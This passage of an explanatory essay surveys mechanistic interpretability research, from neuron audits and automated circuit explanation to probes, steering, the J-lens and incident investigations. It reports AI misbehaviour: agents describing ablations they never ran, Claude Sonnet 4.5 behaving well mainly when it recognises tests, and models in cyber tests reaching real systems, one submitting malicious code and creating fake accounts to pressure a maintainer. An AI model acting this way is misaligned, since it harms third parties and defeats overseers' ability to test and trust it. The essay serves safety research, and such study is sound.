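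Part of Cammarata's argument concerns an early example he helped find. In 2019, he and Chris Olah studied an image-recognition network in which a car detector seemed to spread its information over several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing information about the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published example.

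He also retrained the network, InceptionV1, with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been interpretable, but he judged 99% to 100% of those in the new version to be easily interpretable. Neurons in smaller versions of the network did not combine unrelated things either. They were broader, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for specific kinds.

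Cammarata proposes a different explanation, which he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined two unrelated things, because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy". Following the neuron through training shows that "diy" connects them.

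This evidence seriously weakens the original case for superposition in image models, but it does not rule out superposition in general. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can occur in a tiny network, and that result does not depend on InceptionV1. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already distinguished superposition from neurons that respond to several features. For example, a network could represent features in perpendicular directions that do not line up with its neurons. Every neuron would then appear to respond to a mix of features, even though the network had no more features than neurons.

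Even if every neuron had one clear function, a larger model might still be hard to explain. An MLP layer usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions in which the neurons write cannot all be at right angles to one another. Their outputs would therefore overlap in the stream, and later layers would still have to separate them.

### How clean are the neurons?

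Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. He estimates that another 7% or so have two related jobs and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project he started, which used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons, put the share of interpretable neurons at only about 1.7%.

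The two estimates are based on different standards as well as different models. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity a researcher counts and on what they consider one thing. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He treats the figure as a rough guide and doubts that a single score is very useful.

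*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gave more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

They also grouped each neuron's activations according to which earlier parts of the network drive the neuron and which later parts use its output. Most neurons had either a single group or one that was by far the most important. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare group for tornadoes.

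AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a language model given only the description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because describing a baseball neuron as "sport" would be enough to pass it.

A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activity with values predicted from its description. Removing the neuron caused damage, and the predicted values undid 73% of what such a replacement could undo. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results show that many descriptions are at least partly right about when a neuron is active.

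But good results on ordinary text are not enough in such tests, because people often want explanations precisely when a model might do something unexpected on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked for tests on nonsense, on patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt, and on attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

A neuron's output may be easier to describe than what activates it, because a neuron always writes along the same direction and only the strength and sign change. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

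One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel, and also when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron has the same effect on the output. An automatically generated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

### A small share can be a large number

An explanation needs manageable parts, and not too many of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from the research organisation Transluce, offers encouraging evidence that a small number of parts can account for a single task. It studies how Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to its subject, as in "the parent is" and "the parents are". About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly.

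Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than autoencoder features because they measured an MLP layer's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect removed the remaining gap.

The neurons belong to the model itself, so there is no transcoder to train and no reconstruction error. The researchers also repeated the Dallas experiment in the instruction-tuned Llama. They found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activity. But their method still holds attention fixed, as ordinary attribution graphs do.

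Predicting ordinary text takes far more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising more than 2.9%, the increase that Tigges and colleagues had found. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rose with size in the three other dense families.

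The Goodfire figure also looks less striking for the model as a whole. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but they also kept all of another expert, which is active on every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to about 12%.

The figures of 200 and 286,000 come from different models and measure different things. The smaller figure is for the subject–verb circuit, which only selects between two forms of a verb. The rest of the model is held at its average activity and supplies whatever the test sentences have in common. The larger figure covers everything used to predict ordinary text, from grammar to facts. A small circuit for one choice is therefore weak evidence that a whole prediction has a short explanation.

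### From legible parts to a computation

The descriptions by Tigges and colleagues do well at replacing one neuron while thousands of others work normally. An explanation of the whole model would have to replace all of them. If each simulated neuron is slightly wrong, the errors may build up from layer to layer, as they do in a replacement model built from transcoders. Nobody has shown that a model still works when neuron descriptions replace all of its neurons.

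Even a perfect description of each part of a network could miss the main step of its computation. In the Pizza networks for modular addition, that step is doubling an angle. Only the sum of many neurons does this, so someone who described each neuron separately would never find it.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On automated measures, the descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's. But two years passed before Feucht and colleagues (2026) showed how 28 neurons in the base version of the model work together to represent a sum. A description such as "active when the sum ends in 5" does not show that a neuron's vector is one part of an angle.

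Facts pose the same difficulty. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represent related concepts. A list of those concepts shows what information the model uses, but not how the model combines them into one answer instead of another.

Parts that are hard to combine into an explanation can still be useful. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons chosen by their descriptions can steer a model about as well as trained methods. But researchers can steer a model by changing a part that has a predictable effect without knowing how the model normally uses that part.

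Of the three approaches, sparse training comes closest to explaining how parts compute together. The quotation-mark circuit specifies every connection, and the bracket circuit explains both correct answers and mistakes. This is possible because the circuits are tiny. Twelve nodes form 66 possible pairs, the 205 pieces that VPD needs for an average token form about 21,000, and 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion. Most of these pairs probably do not interact in any important way, but researchers would still have to find the ones that do and explain how they work in larger groups.

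Gao and colleagues expect that their method would produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, and that people might need help from AI systems to understand these circuits. They also acknowledge that capable models may perform some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

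## Can AI systems do the work of explanation?

People still do most of the labelling and grouping in attribution graphs, which can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning. According to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a researcher can take one to two hours to fully annotate one graph. At one graph per token, a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or roughly six months to a year of full-time work. Language models can label parts much faster, and some can also design and run experiments to test a label.

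### Scoring a description

Most automated labelling builds on the method that Bills and colleagues used in 2023 to describe GPT-2's neurons. One language model, the explainer, reads texts in which a neuron's activity is marked and writes a short description of the neuron. Another model, the simulator, reads the description and unmarked texts, and predicts how active the neuron is at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the description doesn't help predict the activity.

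Suppose a feature is active when one of two numbers being added ends in 6 and the other in 9, but the explainer describes it as "the sum ends in 5".

| Sum | Real activity | Predicted activity |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 + 29 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 + 53 | 0 | 0 |
| 41 + 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 + 48 | 0 | 1 |

The description scores 1 on the first four sums and 0.67 on all five. Across all 100 pairs of last digits it would score 0.43, because ten pairs give a sum ending in 5 and the feature is active for only two of them. Anthropic's researchers at first made the same mistake with a real lookup feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

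Testing a description on more varied text can show that it is wrong about when a part is active, but can't show what the part does. For example, two neurons might both respond to "Dallas", with one raising the logit of "Austin" and the other lowering it. The description "active at the word Dallas" would score 1 for both.

Some systems look for counterexamples themselves. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then revises its description of the feature based on the results. The first description of one feature mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The revised description added informal French, which mattered most.

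With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, a revised description ranked first for 79% of 300 features. This is weak evidence that revision helps, because the agent could revise each description up to four times. If all five versions were equally good, one of the four revisions would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

### ADAG

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the whole process, from tracing a circuit to describing its parts. They mainly studied the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, ADAG keeps the neurons that contribute most to the five highest logits and calculates an attribution profile for each one. The profile consists of two lists:

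input attribution from token i = xᵢ × ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to logit j = m × ∂(logit j)/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activity and xᵢ is the embedding of token i. The derivatives are calculated with attention held fixed. The first list shows which words activated the neuron, and the second shows which answers the neuron promoted or suppressed.

People usually label a neuron from the text around the token where it is active. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. Profiles cover the whole prompt, so they can include influences from further away.

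ADAG then groups neurons with similar profiles. It measures how similar two neurons' input lists are (A) and how similar their output lists are (C), sets negative values to zero, and combines them as

similarity = 2AC / (A + C)

If the two "Dallas" neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 but opposite effects on the output, C and their combined similarity are both 0. An ordinary average would be 0.45, which might be high enough for them to end up in the same group. ADAG averages the combined similarity over all prompts on which both neurons appear, then groups neurons using a standard clustering method, with the number of groups still chosen by a researcher.

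Finally, language models write several descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs, and ADAG keeps the ones with the best simulator scores. Arora and colleagues compared these with a human expert's descriptions of eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. The language model's descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while the expert's averaged 0.78 and 0.65. The comparison is biased towards the language model, because the simulator that produced the final scores was also used to pick the best of its 20 attempts.

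Interventions provide independent evidence for some of the groups. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7%, and switching off one labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" instead. Switching off most of the other groups individually had little effect.

ADAG also produced a new result about a prompt that gets Llama to give harmful advice about taking leftover pills in 28% of responses. Switching off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, although 21% of the responses were then incoherent. Doubling the activity of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised it from 28% to 90%.

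Labels can mislead. In the same experiment, switching off another group of neurons, labelled "urgent medication reminders", stopped the harmful advice completely. Arora and colleagues think these neurons help the model follow instructions in general, which the label doesn't suggest.

### Annotating a graph for a few cents

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses a simpler method on graphs from Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini describes each transcoder feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It sorts the 50 most influential features into groups, assigns the rest in batches, and then merges or removes groups that seem redundant or irrelevant. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

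The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the group. It was right 67% of the time for the human-made groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. In a second test, which used texts that activate the features, accuracy was 82% for both kinds of group.

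The method also found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts about capital cities. Suppressing the features for this step made the correct answer less likely, so the groups affect the output.

It did much worse on about 200 addition prompts. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups it made had labels that named an arithmetic mechanism. Most labels named digits, symbols or a general tendency to output numbers. Yet the groups in a sample of 20 of these graphs scored 87% on the first test, where guessing would score 10%. A label such as "plus sign" can be accurate and easy to match to its features without explaining how the model adds.

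Cheap annotation may be more useful for deciding which graphs people should read. The researchers annotated 1,000 graphs of text from Wikipedia, used GPT-5.4 to narrow them down to ten, and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. Gemma named a river when allowed to continue, so it may have been planning to do so, but this mechanism has not been confirmed.

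### Agents that run the experiments

Besides labeling parts, an agent can propose what a component does, write code to test the idea, and revise it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out their roles. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but on the whole they matched them no better than the explanations of a model that read a fixed set of experimental results once.

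Even a match with published findings was hard to interpret, because Claude could list the heads in the indirect object identification circuit and their roles when asked directly, without running any experiments. Some published labels were also doubtful. Researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

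Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. In their system, HyVE, an agent observes each component, proposes a role for it and tests that proposal with an intervention. Human judges also rated a sample of the agents' test plans from 0 to 2.

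| Model | Correct type of role | Correct overall task | Code that ran | Quality of test plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |

There were only five types of role, and always choosing the most common one would have scored 44%. Describing exactly what a component did was harder, and the best model scored 0.59 out of 1. The agents' first ideas usually fitted their observations. The agents failed more often because a test covered only part of the idea or because the code did not run.

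Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in four others it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that an agent investigated the mechanism.

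Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described eight of the ten components in a Llama 3 8B circuit for adding three numbers, and was partly correct about the other two. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it mistook activity that merely correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Each agent had to find the feature that best represented a given concept among 131,072 features in Gemma 2 9B. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for finding features that were active on the right texts, close to the experts' 98.9. The best score for finding features that also pushed the model's output towards the concept was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts. None of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026, which may do better.

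AI systems can also check research. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reruns a project's code and compares the results with the project's report. They tried it on 20 interpretability projects by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, and 51 that they missed. It ran each check three times and counted a problem if any one of them failed, which probably raised the number it found. When it could read a project's files but not run the code, it agreed with the reviewers far less often.

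The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes AI agents that reported ablation experiments that were not in their code, which a reader could not have known from the report alone.

### Explanations too long to read

Automation can produce explanations too long for a person to read. Describing a graph with 585 features at 20 words per feature takes nearly 12,000 words, and that graph explains only one token. Explaining a 1,000-token answer would take 12 million words, or about 800 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

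The case for accepting such explanations is that a computer could still check them. It could replace parts of the model being explained with the activity that the explanation predicts and measure how much the output changes. It could also record what the explanation predicts for new interventions before running them. People wouldn't need to trust the model that wrote the explanation, as long as the checking program was separate and simple enough to inspect. Compact proofs already work this way for tiny networks.

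*Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that AI systems are likely to make progress on interpretability because computers can verify results automatically, at least where the goal is well specified. For example, in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Claude worked on its own overnight and raised a sparse autoencoder's score on a synthetic benchmark from 0.88 to 0.95. But a synthetic benchmark includes the right answers, which nobody has for a production model.

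Without a known correct explanation to compare against, a check can test only what someone has thought to measure. The addition labels, for example, passed their tests without explaining addition. If AI systems write explanations to maximise a score, those explanations may become less informative in ways the score does not detect.

Predicting behaviour is a more demanding test, and the results so far are discouraging. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026) asked agents whether a particular edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. One question, for example, was whether renaming a function's misleading parameters would stop the model from making a coding error. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, but they predicted no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The tools' outputs usually described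 both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. The experiment did not test full circuits, which are meant to show causes.

Another objection is that an explanation can be true without being useful. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) considers a doctor who uses an AI system's prediction, and judges an explanation by whether it helps the doctor notice a mistake. A 12-million-word explanation fails this test even if every word is true. The doctor would need a summary, probably written by another model, and checking the full explanation would not show that the summary included what mattered.

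The doctor would then have to trust the model that wrote the summary. Checking the summary with a different model would help catch random errors, but two models with similar training might miss the same things. If the model that wrote the summary had a reason to hide something, it could write one that was entirely true but left out the important part.

People could check a random sample of the explanation themselves, which would work well for catching careless errors. If 5% of the descriptions were wrong, a sample of 60 would include at least one error about 95% of the time. But suppose an explanation covered 286,000 neurons, about as many as the largest Gemma 3 model needs per token, and only the 20 descriptions that should have revealed a dangerous behaviour were false. A sample of 60 would include any of them only about 0.4% of the time. To find them, people would need tests aimed at that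 behaviour, so they would already have to suspect it.

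## Is a complete account needed to make AI safer?

Companies release models even though nobody has a complete account of how any of them works. Many researchers took up mechanistic interpretability to make AI safer, and they now disagree about whether safety requires such an account. Some still aim to understand whole networks, while others have turned to methods that answer narrower questions about current models. Some critics think full understanding was never a realistic goal.

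### The case for understanding whole networks

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that many of AI's risks are hard to address because nobody can see how models work. Training might give a model a tendency to deceive people, and asking the model about it would be as unreliable as asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers also learn of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, only when somebody finds it. Amodei thinks looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically.

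Amodei calls the long-term aim an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, such as deception or power-seeking. Developers would scan a model, change its training and scan it again, much as doctors check whether a treatment is working. In April 2025 he bet strongly that this would be possible within five to ten years. He also set Anthropic the nearer goal of getting interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As of December 2026, nobody has shown that it can do this.

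Amodei's argument supports better detection of a model's problems more directly than it supports a complete account of the model. When he wrote the essay, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, researchers had found around 3% at best. But a scan could find most of a model's problems and leave much of the model unexplained, just as a hospital scan can reveal a tumour without explaining how the brain thinks.

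In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the goal of full understanding. Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, compares ordinary experiments on a model to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a little information, and the combined results can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals that the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Seeing the state directly matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be honest or might be behaving well only because it expects a test.

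Gao also argues that the most powerful AI systems will probably look very different from current models, and that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who understands why the method works has a better chance of knowing which changes would break it.

Full understanding may sound too vague to measure, but Gao proposes concrete tests. One replaces a model's activity with the activity that the explanations predict, and another applies causal scrubbing, the test that exposed gaps in the account of induction heads. The strictest versions currently give every existing method a score of zero, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao regards this as room for progress. The 2022 circuit for indirect objects contained 26 heads with 64 channels each, while the sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.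 (The sparse circuits belong to models that OpenAI trained to be interpretable, so the comparison flatters the newer method.)

Gao hopes researchers can first build a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, then use what they learned to build an interpretable GPT-2. He accepts that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible, but thinks the benefits would be large enough to justify trying.

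### Can a terabyte fit into a paragraph?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that mechanistic interpretability can explain an advanced model in terms a person can hold in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so it would have to compress the model at least a billionfold. If so short a description captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

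A shorter description of a model has to leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the edge cases, unusual situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, and the risks often lie there. An explanation that covers only typical behaviour could therefore be least informative when safety depends on it.

The small networks support part of this argument. Nanda and colleagues could reduce 226,000 weights to a few waves because modular addition follows a simple rule, and a far smaller program could do the same job. No comparable rule covers everything a language model does. Size is not the only obstacle, since ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters.

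Nobody needs to hold the whole explanation in mind at once. Programmers maintain software too long to memorise by reading the parts relevant to a particular fault. A reply to Gao's essay explains why this is harder with a neural network. To be certain about one part, a person would also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer, which requires going through all the detail. They could settle for an answer that is probably right, but self-repair and attention heads that work against the correct answer make even this difficult in practice. The reply also raises the question of how the ambitious programme would differ from the practical one if probable answers were enough.

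Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the returns from more than a decade of work in the field have been "roughly nonexistent". For example, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drive a network's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

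In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts considers that kind of verdict unfair. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of inspecting an image network to design one of the best image classifiers of the time. The discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and work on the causal structure of language models improved steering. These examples show that interpretability has been useful, but most of them made AI systems more capable, so they are weaker evidence that it makes AI safer. Cammarata's more recent optimism about neurons would also change the outlook if it proves justified.

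Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they recommend starting from patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of individual molecules. In representation engineering, the approach they favour, researchers find the pattern for a property such as honesty and strengthen or suppress it. They also point out that Amodei's MRI comparison suits this approach, because an MRI scan shows which brain areas are active but cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

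### Two laboratories change course

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, now heads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up complete reverse engineering as its aim. They were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own. Dictionary methods left persistent errors, self-repair made the results of interventions harder to interpret, and models that were interpretable by design remained too expensive at the frontier. Models had also begun to use tools and write long chains of reasoning, which most existing methods could not handle.

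The DeepMind team spent much of its time in 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Researchers judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of active units, and the scores improved. But nobody knew what a better score meant in practice. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were more useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model has information about a person.

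The DeepMind team now begins with a safety problem and chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on a current model that should indicate progress on the real problem. It tries the simplest methods first, such as rewriting the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail. Proxy tasks can mislead; for example, a lie detector that recognises only thoughts as explicit as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and miss real deception. The team still regards full reverse engineering as one of several reasonable bets, but thinks another researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

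Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main focus used to be a long-term effort to break models into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. The team now concentrates more on work that could affect safety immediately or within six to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. The update appeared on 3 December 2026, about 20 months after Amodei promised that Anthropic would double down on interpretability.

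Lindsey explains that Anthropic increasingly needs these methods to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to find out why it happened. Models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Both reasons concern urgency, and they would apply even if the older programme were going well.

Critics worry that this emphasis will displace work on understanding models. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that interpretability methods take extra effort but have to compete with methods that don't use a model's internals. The methods that score best then survive, even if nobody learns from them how the model works. Yogesh's example is a tool that describes a model's activity in words. Nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given description, and the tool may describe thoughts that the model never had.

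A commenter on the DeepMind post objects more broadly that people can rarely predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton could not have planned his work on mechanics around its later applications, especially if he had considered only plans that would produce useful results within ten years.

The DeepMind approach leaves some room for understanding. One suggested proxy task is to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving someone, which is hard to do reliably without knowing what causes the deception. The team also allows curiosity-driven research, but aims to look for a practical test of the results after about two weeks. That limit would probably have ruled out some of the work on small networks, where researchers often needed much longer to understand what they had found.

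### Probes, steering and the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The simplest practical methods do not trace a computation at all. A probe, the kind of small classifier that researchers used to look for planned rhymes, usually calculates

probability = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the residual stream at one position, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For a stream of 8,000 numbers, this takes about 8,000 multiplications per token, a tiny fraction of what the model itself needs. A developer can therefore run a probe for, say, harmful requests on every conversation.

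Steering changes the activity instead of reading it. Researchers can record the activity on two contrasting prompts, A and B, and use the difference as a vector:

v = h(A) − h(B)

new activity = h − α × v

The number α sets the strength. Subtracting v moves the model away from whatever distinguishes A from B.

Anthropic used this method before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to the DeepMind team, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action when it noticed one, so the tests were measuring whether it could tell it was being tested.

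When Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This intervention inside the model revealed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. Nanda presents the audit as an example for the field to follow in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

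Steering may have caused some of the bad behaviour behind the 8% figure, because a vector strong enough to suppress the model's awareness of a test might also weaken its judgement. The DeepMind team considers ruling this out a core difficulty of such work. Comparing the result with the effects of random vectors of the same size would help, though a random vector might not damage the same abilities. Even with this doubt, the audit showed that a score of 0% was no reason to trust the model.

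### Reading unspoken concepts

In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. It lists words that the model seems ready to output at some point, whether or not it ever does.

An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies the activity at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. *U-Space* (2026) points out that this treats all the remaining layers as if they did nothing. The J-lens estimates their average effect first. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the calculation as

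J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

readout = softmax(W × N(J(l) × h(l)))

Here h(l, t) is the activity at layer l and position t, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's activity at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h(l, t) would change h(final, t′), averaged over many texts and positions. N is the model's final normalisation and W is the unembedding matrix.

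Suppose the activity at a middle layer is (2, 1), and the unembedding matrix uses the first number as the score for "France" and the second as the score for "Japan". The logit lens ranks "France" first. If later layers usually halve the first number and triple the second, the J-lens gets (1, 3) and ranks "Japan" first.

The concepts the lens finds also affect what the model does. Anthropic reports that once the concept "France" is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers prevented Claude from using these representations, it still held normal conversations but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

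The same experiment shows that fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly don't depend on the representations the lens reads. The lens might therefore reveal a deliberate plan to deceive someone but miss a bad habit that has become as automatic as grammar. Because J is an average over many texts, the list of words also doesn't show which earlier activity put "France" on the list for this prompt, or how the model got from "France" to its answer.

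The readings are also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very erratic derivatives that corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts a layer's activity into clusters, calculates a separate J for each, and learns how to weight them, mostly by discarding the bad ones. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe the work as preliminary.

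The original lens is also unreliable in roughly the first third of the network and in the last few layers, which mainly represent the token the model is about to output. The J++ lens incorporates an earlier variant, the R-lens, which was designed to read early layers more clearly. *U-Space*, which studies how uncertainty arises in models, found no such improvement from the R-lens on the task it studied.

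### Investigating real incidents

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models had acted against real people during its hacking tests. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

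Claude models had broken into real systems in four other cases, during tests in which they had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for such cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026, which the company found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. It found no other cases as serious.

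That search shows how much reading text can accomplish, and why any monitor of internal activity would need to be very accurate. The first stage flagged about one transcript in 52. A probe that wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 would have produced about 481,000 false alarms.

Finding an incident does not explain why it happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning would explain why a model dismissed evidence that its targets were real. A transcript can support that explanation, but a model's written reasoning can differ from what it computes, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer to a cosine problem.

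Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that the interpretability team has invested heavily in them. A partial answer can be enough for this purpose. For example, evidence about whether a model believed it was in a simulation could change how its developer trains the next model, even if the rest of the computation stays unexplained.

### Proof of absence or better odds

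People who disagree about whether a complete account is needed often want to use it for different purposes. To prove that a model will never deceive anyone, researchers would have to rule out every mechanism that could produce deception, including ones that no test has activated. They cannot do this with an incomplete account, because the missing part could contain such a mechanism. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

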